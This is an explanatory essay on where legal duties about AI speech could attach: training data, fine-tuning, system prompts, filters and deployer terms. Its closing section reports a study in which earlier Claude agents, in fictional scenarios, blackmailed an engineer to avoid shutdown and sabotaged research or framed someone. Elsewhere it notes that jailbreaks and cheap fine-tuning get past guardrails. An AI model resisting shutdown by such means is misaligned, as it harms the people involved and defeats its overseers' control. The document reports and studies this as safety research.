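# Where in an AI System Should Legal Duties About Speech Apply?

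## What a speech obligation is, and the layers of an AI system it could bind

A speech obligation is a legal duty about what an AI system's output must contain, must not contain or must disclose. Publishers, broadcasters and advertisers have long had similar duties. Governments are now extending them to chatbots and image generators, but they are harder to apply there than to a newspaper article because no one person writes a chatbot's reply. The wording depends on the data the model learned from, later training that shaped its behaviour, instructions from whoever runs the service, software that screens the result, and contracts with the businesses and people who use the service. Several companies often share control over these.

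A duty can therefore attach at any of five layers: the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt, the output, and the terms that bind deployers (those who put the system to use). The question is which layer suits a given duty, and whether the law should pick one at all. A legislature can also prescribe a result and leave the method to the company, or split the duty among several actors.

### Four duties of four kinds

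A speech obligation can prohibit speech, impose liability for falsehood, require neutrality or require disclosure. An example of each kind makes the comparison concrete.

The prohibition comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added it to the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the ban became applicable on 2 December 2026. By then, regulators had investigated the chatbot Grok over sexualised deepfakes, many of them of women and minors. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat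 deepfakes* (2026), an update to Grok's image-editing tools had opened a loophole. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions, or realistic ones to which the person explicitly consented, and software cannot tell from an image whether the person consented.

Defamation law is an example of liability for falsehood. Whoever is legally responsible for a false and damaging claim about a named person may have to pay damages, though nobody forbids the statement in advance. Language models readily produce such claims. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) explains that a model repeatedly picks a likely next word, or piece of a word, and has no built-in way to check whether the result is correct. The first libel suits over ChatGPT's statements date from 2023.

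A duty of political neutrality would forbid a chatbot from systematically favouring one party or outlook. Complaints about such bias began soon after chatbots were released. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, recalls the outcry when users found that ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research finding that most models lean liberal and centre on the United States, though some lean conservative on particular issues. They add that a reply can be biased in what it selects and emphasises even if it contains nothing false. A single poem is weak evidence either way, because neutrality is a property of many replies taken together. People also disagree about what counts as neutral. The Chinese government, for example, has criticised Chinese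 companies' own models for a pro-Western slant.

Disclosure is the least intrusive of the four, since it adds information and removes none. One example is the duty to label AI-made content, which a company can meet without judging whether the content is true, fair or decent. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots in the European Union have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. AI-made content must also carry a machine-readable mark, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives an extended date of 2 December 2026 for that requirement.

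### One reply, followed through five layers

Suppose a regional newspaper builds a chatbot on a language model that it licenses from a large AI company. A reader asks about a local councillor, and the chatbot falsely says that a court convicted the councillor of bribery. Each layer of the system either contributed to that false statement or could have stopped it.

The model began as an untrained neural network. In a stage called pretraining, its developer trained it on an immense body of text, mostly from the public web, until it could predict what comes next. Pretraining produces the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers in a file that anyone who holds it can copy. If councillors' names often appear near bribery trials in the text, the parameters make the model more likely to pair them. The developer controls training data curation, which means choosing and removing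 text before the model is trained on it. Changing those choices later is expensive because it means training again. *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (Ohm, 2024) put the cost of pretraining at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and cited estimates above $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies tend to leave a finished base model alone and eventually replace it, so a new rule about training data would take effect mainly in the next model.

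A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. It does not reliably hold a conversation, and it will produce racist abuse or bomb-making advice as readily as a recipe. Fine-tuning changes this behaviour. The developer can train the model on examples of good replies. The developer can also have people rank the model's replies, train a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings, and adjust the chatbot's parameters until its replies score well. The fine-tuning objective is whatever behaviour the examples demonstrate or the scores reward. For the newspaper's chatbot, it might be declining to repeat a criminal accusation without a source. The cost of fine-tuning varies widely. Ohm calculated that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10,000 long sentences cost about $8 at OpenAI's rates in early 2024. OpenAI spent millions of dollars and many months steering GPT-4 away from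 dangerous and offensive replies. The company that holds a model decides who else may fine-tune it until it publishes the weights, after which anyone with some data and modest skill can.

Next the newspaper adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software places before every conversation, usually out of the reader's sight. The prompt might tell the model to answer from the newspaper's archive and avoid discussing criminal allegations. The model processes these instructions together with the reader's question, without any change to its parameters. An employee can rewrite the prompt in minutes, using very little computation.

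Before the reply reaches the reader, an output classifier may score it and block or alter it if the score passes a set threshold. Companies have adapted many such tools from social media moderation, and some classifiers are themselves machine learning models. Other filters are much simpler, such as Ohm's example of one that stops a chatbot from ever producing a particular person's name, to guard against defamation. This filter reliably blocks the name, but it misses nicknames and descriptions ("the councillor for the harbour ward") and blocks true statements about the person as well as false ones.

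Deployer terms regulate the people who use a system rather than the text it produces. The AI company's contract may require the newspaper to add safeguards, and a usage policy may threaten users with suspension, as OpenAI's did in Gahntz's account. Terms are easier to write than to enforce. A licence can accompany a model file, but nothing in the file makes anyone obey it. In 2022, a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model that readily produced hate speech, to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company blocked downloads because it could find no licence or access control that would restrict the model to research.

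| Layer | What a change alters | Who controls it | Rough cost of a change | Does the change travel with a copied model file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model first learns, and so its parameters | The developer of the base model, usually a very large company | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, if it means training again | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The parameters, towards rewarded or demonstrated behaviour | The developer, and anyone else with access to the model, data and some skill | From a few dollars to millions | Yes, though the next holder can fine-tune again |
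| System prompt | The instructions that precede each conversation | Whoever operates the service | Negligible | No |
| Output classifier | Which replies reach the user | Whoever operates the service | From almost nothing to very expensive | No |
| Deployer terms | What customers and users may do, and what follows if they break the rules | Whoever drafts the contract, licence or policy | Little to draft, more to monitor and enforce | A licence can go with the file but cannot enforce itself |

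The costs in the table, except those of deployer terms, follow Ohm's 2024 comparison. The last column matters once the model file leaves the developer's servers. People who use a model through the developer's website cannot avoid its system prompt and classifiers, but people who run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) have only the safeguards that remain in the parameters and any they install themselves.

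### What the choice of layer settles

The layer a legislature chooses to regulate determines who pays to comply. A duty on training data falls on the few companies and states that can afford pretraining. A duty to run a classifier falls on every business that offers a chatbot to the public, including the newspaper, and may burden a small business more than a large one.

The choice of layer also affects who decides what people may read. If the law dictates a sentence in the system prompt, officials write the rule. Under liability for results, a company's engineers and lawyers decide which replies are too risky to allow, and the public may never learn which ones they ruled out.

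The layers also differ in how precisely they can be controlled. A filter can target a single name, while fine-tuning can make a type of reply rare but not rule it out. Removing text from a training set is even less precise. Ji and colleagues describe a study in which filtering the data made harmful text less likely but also lowered the model's scores on standard tests. Ohm favours fine-tuning as the usual target for law because of such trade-offs, but others disagree, for various reasons.

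The European image ban does not specify which layer of a system companies must change. Its explanatory recital lists possible safeguards at every layer: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, content filters, usage restrictions and channels for reporting abuse. If a system is not meant to produce the banned images but foreseeably can, the law requires its safeguards to be reasonable and adequate. Companies can use whatever works, but they cannot know in advance exactly how much is enough.

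### Models, systems and two European laws

Engineers and lawyers both distinguish a model from a system, and this distinction can be used to sort the layers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a present-day model as trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the world. The AI Act draws the same distinction in *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), under which a model is an essential component of a system but needs additions, such as a user interface, to become one. By these definitions, training data and fine-tuning shape the model, and the system prompt is part of the system. A classifier with its own trained parameters is harder to place, though Sun and colleagues count filters that a company bundles with its model as parts of the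 system.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model was inherently capable of producing sexual content and that their app merely exposed this capability. The court looked instead at what they had added, including how they had changed the system prompt and configured the safety constraints, and held them responsible. If it had accepted their argument, the model's developer would have been the natural defendant.

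The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It governs the marketing and use of AI systems. It bans certain practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems, requires disclosure in some situations, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and fit into many products. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The newspaper would probably be both, even though it never trained a model, because it built a chatbot under its own name and runs it for its readers, while the reader at home is neither. The Act divides its duties between these roles, and fines can reach 7 per cent of a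 company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, mainly platforms and search engines, and focuses on content that already exists. Its tools include procedures for reporting illegal content and, for the largest services, an assessment of the risks they pose to society. Although the DSA was not written for language models, Kuenzler and Schmid hold that it applies when a platform it covers builds one into its service, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. On this reading, the DSA would cover a chatbot inside a very large search engine but might well not cover the newspaper's chatbot, which stands alone on its own website.

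### Three tests, and a cost

Enforceability is whether a regulator or court can identify, reach and compel the party that controls a layer. On paper, the amended text of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), binds providers who place systems or models on the Union market even if they are based elsewhere. Large developers are easy to find, but a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model, retrains it and makes sexual images of a neighbour is much harder to find. If the activity is purely personal, the hobbyist is not a deployer under the Act, so other laws, including criminal law, have to cover it.

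Auditability is whether someone outside the company can verify that a layer complies. An inspector could read a system prompt in an afternoon, provided the company hands over the one it really uses. Training data can run to hundreds of terabytes, and Ji and colleagues observe that even developers generally don't know everything theirs contains. Anyone with an account can examine outputs, so a missing label is easy to spot. Political slant is harder to establish because an auditor would need a large set of test questions and some agreement on what a neutral answer looks like.

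Robustness is whether a safeguard still works when users try to defeat it or when the weights are public. Users attack hosted chatbots with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. People who have the model file can more simply run it without the filters. Sun and colleagues note that even light fine-tuning, which takes very little computing power, can get around a model's guardrails. The image ban partly addresses this by requiring providers to account for foreseeable circumvention, but only where the circumvention needs no significant technical modification.

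A safeguard might pass all three tests and still be a poor choice if it suppresses too much lawful speech. Over-removal happens when a rule or filter aimed at unlawful material also blocks lawful material, and it can easily happen by accident. For a time, the image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised pictures by refusing prompts that contained certain words about the human reproductive system, such as "cervix".

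## The case for regulating training data

The law can act earliest by regulating training data, before a model has learned anything. Advocates of this approach start from the idea that a model cannot easily produce what it never learned. A language model trained on little racist abuse has little to imitate, and an image generator trained without pictures of naked bodies can only approximate what one looks like.

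Supporters of regulating training data also doubt that later training removes unwanted material. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave models extra training on cleaner text. The models then produced less abuse spontaneously but could still produce it when prompted, and the researchers asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes later evidence about direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse replies. DPO left the internal features linked to toxic text in place, and the model learned to bypass them, so someone who undoes the fine-tuning may find the old capability intact. Cleaning the corpus first might avoid this problem. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on cleaned text were much less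 toxic and did about as well on other tasks, though they wrote slightly worse.

Regulating training data also has practical advantages. Few companies can afford to pretrain a large model, so a regulator has few to supervise. One correction reaches every product built on the model. If the developer had kept false stories about the councillor out of the training data, its customers would not each have to filter them, and the newspaper could not bring them back by rewriting its system prompt.

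### China's pass marks

China has written unusually detailed rules of this kind. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the current text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Its predecessor was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Both list 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values, including subversion of state power, harm to the national image, and obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation, unauthorised use of a person's likeness, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

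Before a company collects data from a website, data supplier or open dataset, it samples the source. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means falling under one of the first 29 risks, the company must not collect from that source. After collection it samples the data again and applies the same limit. TC260's *Draft for Feedback* (2023) would have required companies to keep a blacklist of failed sources. The later texts dropped the blacklist but kept the threshold, so companies still must not use those sources.

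Next the company filters all the remaining data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. Its keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and change at least once a week. Each of the eight "core values" risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list contains.

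People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of those items must pass.

The remaining tests apply to the finished model, so the drafters evidently did not expect a clean corpus to be enough. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent. It also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Finally, it asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. This limit stops a company from passing with a model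 that won't discuss China at all.

Much of this is formally optional. The standard's catalogue entry classes it as "recommended", and the 96 and 98 per cent pass marks appear in an appendix offered "for reference". The pressure to comply comes from a requirement that services that could influence public opinion file with the internet regulator. Under the 2024 document, companies had to submit a safety assessment when they filed. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the regulator may take down services that have not filed. The 2024 document also required anyone building on another company's model to choose one already on file, which let the regulator influence many products through a few models.

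However, companies may assess themselves if senior managers sign the report. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standards, finds it unclear how closely companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models.

The pass marks are also looser than they sound. In a corpus of a billion documents, a 96 per cent pass mark allows 40 million to fail, and the 5 per cent limit on each source will not catch them if they are spread evenly. The software check allows only 20 million failures, but it counts only what keywords and classifiers detect. A company that used the same classifier to filter its data and to mark the result would pass regardless of what the classifier had missed. Because of sampling error, a human check of 4,000 documents would still pass a corpus containing 45 million bad ones about 7 per cent of the time.

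Whether 40 million bad documents matter depends on the harm. Scattered among a billion documents, they might barely affect a chatbot's usual tone. But a handful of pages could be all the training data contains about a local councillor.

### Europe's duty to disclose

The European Union requires companies to describe their training data but sets no comparable limit on what that data may contain. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection.

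In July 2025 the European Commission issued a form for these summaries, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The first part covers the provider, the model and the types of data. The second covers where the data came from, including public datasets, scraped websites, users' own data and synthetic data. The last covers processing, including the removal of illegal content. Providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that reported training on 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, could still fully satisfy this duty.

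Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began to apply. Four smaller developers had published one, and the best, for the Swiss model Apertus, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft had posted a document with a similar layout for its Phi-4 model, which earned a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. When asked whether it had trained on public datasets, Microsoft replied that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

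That search took place before anyone could enforce the duty, because the Commission only gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which xAI has challenged in court.

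The councillor cannot learn from a summary whether the corpus contains a false story about the bribery trial, and outsiders cannot easily prove that a summary is complete. But they can use it to decide where to look. One of the most serious discoveries about training data came from a dataset that anyone could inspect.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, published in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that 3,226 entries appeared to lead to child sexual abuse material. Outside experts confirmed about a thousand of them. Thiel relied largely on hashes,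 digital fingerprints that let software detect known abuse images without anyone having to view them again. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case for banning material from training data. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, whatever the holder intends, and each copy wrongs the child it shows even if no model is ever trained on it. Known images are also unusually easy to identify, because child protection organisations maintain lists of their hashes. A company can check every file against these lists without weighing context or artistic value.

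A random check of 4,000 entries would almost certainly have missed the problem. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, so the chance of including even one was roughly 0.2 per cent. The Chinese standard does deal sensibly with datasets made of links, since a company that uses one must treat the linked content as data it collected itself.

Even a perfect ban on abuse images in training data would not stop a model from producing new ones, because a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. The withdrawal of LAION-5B also did not change the models already trained on it.

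### What a word list removed

With most other material, someone has to decide what counts as objectionable, and crude methods remove much harmless text. An early example is the filter used for C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers built around 2019. It removed every page containing any word on a public list of obscenities and slurs.

Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues examined the blocklist's effects in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published in 2021. Using software to estimate each page's dialect, they found that the blocklist had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to have been removed than pages that mentioned any other identity group they examined. When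 they grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

Developers can now use classifiers that take context into account, so these figures don't describe a modern filter. But China's standard still calls for a keyword list, far longer than the one behind C4, although a single match doesn't have to rule out a document. A law that punished companies for what their filters missed, but not for what they wrongly removed, would encourage crude filtering. Chinese companies have to show that their models will answer legitimate questions, but they face no equivalent test of what their filters deleted from the corpus.

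### Does cleaner data make a model easier to control?

C4 later served as the clean corpus in an experiment that challenges the case for cleaning. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of language models, each with one billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 text. Across the series, they increased the share of 4chan text in the training data from zero to 25 per cent, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

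They then tried four ways of making the models less toxic. The first was to instruct the model to be respectful. The next two were forms of fine-tuning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good replies. The last was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. To measure the results, they gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and used software to score the replies from 0 to 100.

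| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was the less toxic of the two, though the difference was small after supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more examples of abuse forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later methods can target with less damage to the model's other abilities. For steering, the benefit peaked when about 10 per cent of the training data came from 4chan. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary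 text, but weak steering made it only slightly worse.

The researchers also used an automated attack to try to jailbreak the models on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the clean model and 82 per cent against the other. Strong steering cut those rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent, respectively.

China's rules would have excluded the model that responded best to treatment, because 4chan would fail the 5 per cent limit on sources. That is a serious objection to a fixed ceiling on toxic text, but it is weaker where nobody can ensure that the later treatment stays in place. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep steering switched on, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off, and would then have the more toxic of the two models. A downloaded copy would keep the effect of DPO, but only until someone fine-tuned the model again.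 Developers of some released models have filtered their data for this reason. The models in the experiment were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers advise developers to find the right proportion for themselves.

Experiments that favour cleaning training data tend to measure different outcomes, such as bias, from experiments that don't. Ohm warned in 2024 that removing objectionable text before pretraining might leave a model both weaker and still biased. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports only the first half of that warning. In this study of small models, 3.39 per cent of the sentences in the corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced bias significantly and harmed performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the improvement came from removing the toxic text and not from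 shrinking the corpus. When a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases.

Together, the experiments suggest that cleaning the training data improves a model that people will use as it is. If a company plans to keep correcting the model, cleaning may make that harder. None of the experiments measured defamation, political balance or sexual images.

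### Which duties a data rule could express

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) propose in *Mapping AI Policy* that interventions further upstream are generally blunter. The four sample duties support this to different degrees.

The ban on sexual images made without consent is the one that a data rule could come closest to enforcing, because a generator trained on no sexual images would struggle to make them. But whether an image is banned depends on the consent of the person it shows, which no property of the training data can determine. A model trained only on lawful pornography and lawful holiday photographs can still learn enough to make a fake nude image of a neighbour. A data rule strong enough to prevent this would have to exclude nearly all nudity, including the pictures that the European ban deliberately leaves lawful.

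Defamation is less suited to a data rule, because it depends on facts about one person. True reports that name the councillor as a witness in a bribery trial could be enough to make a model say falsely that the councillor was convicted. Removing every false statement about every named person would mean investigating each claim in the corpus. China's standard lists defamation as a risk in training data, but someone checking 4,000 random items would rarely know which accusations were true. The minimum contents of the standard's keyword list also don't cover wrongs against individuals. A data rule could at most require a developer to remove a statement that a court had already found false. That would protect the person only in models trained afterwards, and only from repetition of that claim.

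To require politically neutral training data, a legislature would first have to define a neutral corpus. It could give each party the same amount of text, match each party's share of the vote, or accept the existing mix of views in the press, and each choice would favour someone. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar difficulty with "misleading", which is extraordinarily hard to define apolitically. They also report that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Even a balanced corpus would not guarantee balanced answers, because later fine-tuning can change them. China avoids the problem of defining neutrality by naming the political content it wants removed, which is workable but not neutral.

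A rule about training data cannot impose the labelling duty. Image generators sometimes copy marks in their training images. In its 2023 lawsuit against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images showed that Stable Diffusion had produced distorted versions of its watermark. But a reliable label has to appear on every output and on nothing else, so the company must add it when the model generates the image or afterwards.

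## The case for regulating fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters as pretraining, but a developer can do it after the model exists, usually at a fraction of the cost, and can try again if the first attempt fails. For these reasons, Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 that most legal duties about a model's behaviour should apply at the fine-tuning stage. He allowed for exceptions, such as when copying the training data was unlawful, since later adjustments are unlikely to cure that.

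### Ohm's four stages

Ohm divides the shaping of a model into pretraining, fine-tuning, in-context learning and filtering. In-context learning is how the text of a conversation, including any system prompt, affects later replies. Filters can screen both users' requests and the model's replies.

Ohm uses a modest goal, making a model polite, to show the weakness of pretraining. To do this in pretraining, a developer would have to find the rude passages among billions of texts, and would miss many of them and delete polite ones by mistake. In fine-tuning, a few thousand labelled examples of polite and rude language might be enough, or even a few hundred, because the model can already handle language and needs to learn only one new behavior. Ohm cites an experiment in which OpenAI researchers reduced unwanted replies with just 80 handwritten questions and answers. If the model is still rude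 after months of pretraining, the developer will not start again and will have to correct it in fine-tuning anyway.

Ohm would regulate pretraining only to address traits as basic as how a model represents language. If a Chinese company's model has a pro-Western slant because most of its training text is in English, changing the mix of languages may be the best remedy.

He objects to filters because they no longer apply once someone separates the model from its surrounding software, though he accepts that OpenAI is unlikely to let most people do this with GPT-4. He also concedes that a filter can be the most reliable tool for a narrow rule, such as a court order to keep one person's name out of a chatbot's replies. He expects judges to order companies to install or change filters, and thinks they often should.

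Ohm prefers fine-tuning for broader rules because it balances power, precision and disruption. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the effect lasts across conversations and carries over to copies of the model. Ohm pictures the process as a funnel. A change at the wide end, pretraining, affects everything the model does, while a change at the narrow end has fewer side effects. Having fewer side effects should appeal to a judge who wants to protect one person's reputation without changing anything else. Developers can also fine-tune in steps, testing after each one whether the fix worked and whether it broke something.

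Fine-tuning is less exact than the funnel makes it look. Ohm himself warns that training a model not to defame someone might make it worse at mathematics or slightly more racist, and that nobody can reliably predict such effects. His point about legal drafting favors fine-tuning only if the law becomes more specific. He observes that laws tend to require models to be "fair" or "truthful", which gives engineers no specific instruction for pretraining, but these words give little more guidance for fine-tuning.

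### A single point for every content rule

From the New World, a reader-supported newsletter, goes further and proposes a "single point of intervention" at the end of fine-tuning, just before a product reaches its users. Legislators and regulators would apply all their rules about content there, which could cover subjects such as misinformation, fraud, threats, privacy, discrimination, medical information and the risk of chemical or nuclear weapons. Regulators would treat everything earlier as research and leave it alone.

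The main argument is that if each stage of an AI product has its own content rules, new companies pay compliance costs several times over for one policy goal. Separate companies may handle hardware, data, pretraining, fine-tuning and distribution. *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* compares AI regulation to environmental permitting in the United States, where every federal agency has its own procedures under the same statute and the resulting delays obstruct solar and wind projects. The newsletter was specifically criticizing President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which divided the work among many agencies.

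*Towards a Sane Compromise on AI* cites David Rozado's work as evidence that fine-tuning is enough. Rozado changed ChatGPT's political preferences for less than $300 in computing costs. He also found some leading models to be politically neutral, and the newsletter concludes that bias from training data is either insignificant or trivial to correct. This conclusion goes too far, because the experiment showed that a model's leanings are cheap to move, but not that they can be moved to a midpoint the public would accept as neutral. If a regulator can have a model corrected for $300, someone else can also undo the correction for a similar sum.

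A single point of regulation also suits some duties much better than others. Fine-tuning could train a chatbot to say that it is an AI, but the chatbot would sometimes fail to do so, while a few lines of ordinary software would add the label every time. For fraud and sexual images, the same output can be lawful or unlawful depending on facts outside the model, such as the user's intentions. The proposal is more persuasive as a limit on regulators, since it would stop them from regulating earlier research to solve problems that a developer can fix later.

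### How a norm becomes a training signal

Suppose the law bars a chatbot from repeating a criminal accusation without a source. Before that rule can affect a model's parameters, engineers have to convert it into a training signal that makes some replies more likely and others less likely.

Developers can use demonstrations, in which staff write questions about people and suitable replies, and training makes those replies more probable, word by word. The norm then exists only in the examples, so if they are all about politicians, the model might not treat a schoolteacher with the same care.

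Another method is to train a reward model on people's preference ratings. The model usually gives each reply a single score, and the gap between two scores determines its estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. The norm therefore depends on who the raters are and what they know. A rater who has never heard of the councillor may prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. If 60 per cent of raters like one answer to a political question and 40 per cent like another, training pushes the chatbot towards the majority's choice. Expert raters help, but Ohm notes that specialists in subjects such as hate speech and election misinformation are expensive, and that this kind of data can cost more than the far larger datasets used for pretraining.

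A developer can also keep the norm in words by writing down principles and having a second model, instead of human raters, judge the chatbot's replies against them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a long document of this kind that it calls a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turned it into training examples. Claude invented a situation based on one section, drafted a reply, and rewrote the reply to fit that section as closely as possible. Written principles look the most like legislation, and outsiders can read them if the company publishes them. But what they mean in practice depends on how the second model interprets them.

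### Three drafts of a neutrality duty

A law on fine-tuning could prescribe the examples, the reward or the measured result. For a duty of political neutrality, a rule about examples might read:

> A provider shall fine-tune its model on the regulator's published set of political questions and answers, and on no other examples about parties, candidates or pending legislation.

An inspector could check this by comparing files. However, officials would be writing the chatbot's political answers, a power any governing party would be tempted to abuse. American developers would claim an editorial right to make their own training choices. The answers would also need updating whenever a new party or controversy appeared.

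A rule about the reward is harder to draft. The obvious wording would tell raters to give equal scores to replies that differ only in the party they favour. But this would leave an existing slant in place, because a model that always favoured one party would score just as well as a model that always favoured the other. The reward has to depend on a comparison:

> When training a model on political subjects, a provider shall use matching questions about each party in the legislature and reduce the reward in proportion to any difference in tone, detail or willingness to answer.

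A model could satisfy this rule by refusing every political question, so the rule would need a cap on refusals like the one in China's standard. The rule would also encourage false balance. If one party's leader has been convicted of fraud and the other's has not, accurate answers about the two should differ.

The last version leaves the training to the company and tests the model that comes out:

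> Before release, and after any later fine-tuning, a model shall be tested on 1,000 pairs of questions that differ only in which of two parties they name. Its refusal rates for the two parties shall differ by no more than two percentage points, and neither rate shall exceed 10 per cent.

Even this simple test would produce some wrong results. A perfectly even-handed model that refused 5 per cent of questions about each party would fail roughly 4 per cent of the time by chance, if its answers were independent. Refusals are easy to count, but measuring slant in tone or emphasis would require a judge, human or automated, whose neutrality people would dispute. The draft also doesn't require that the model be tested without its system prompt and filters, so a company could pass without any fine-tuning.

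### Does the training carry over?

All three drafts assume that a model will apply what it learned in training to new questions. Kutasov and colleagues tested this assumption at Anthropic, though with a different kind of misconduct. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models working as autonomous agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, and the researchers concluded that it had not carried over to situations where the models could use tools.

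Researchers tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
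| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

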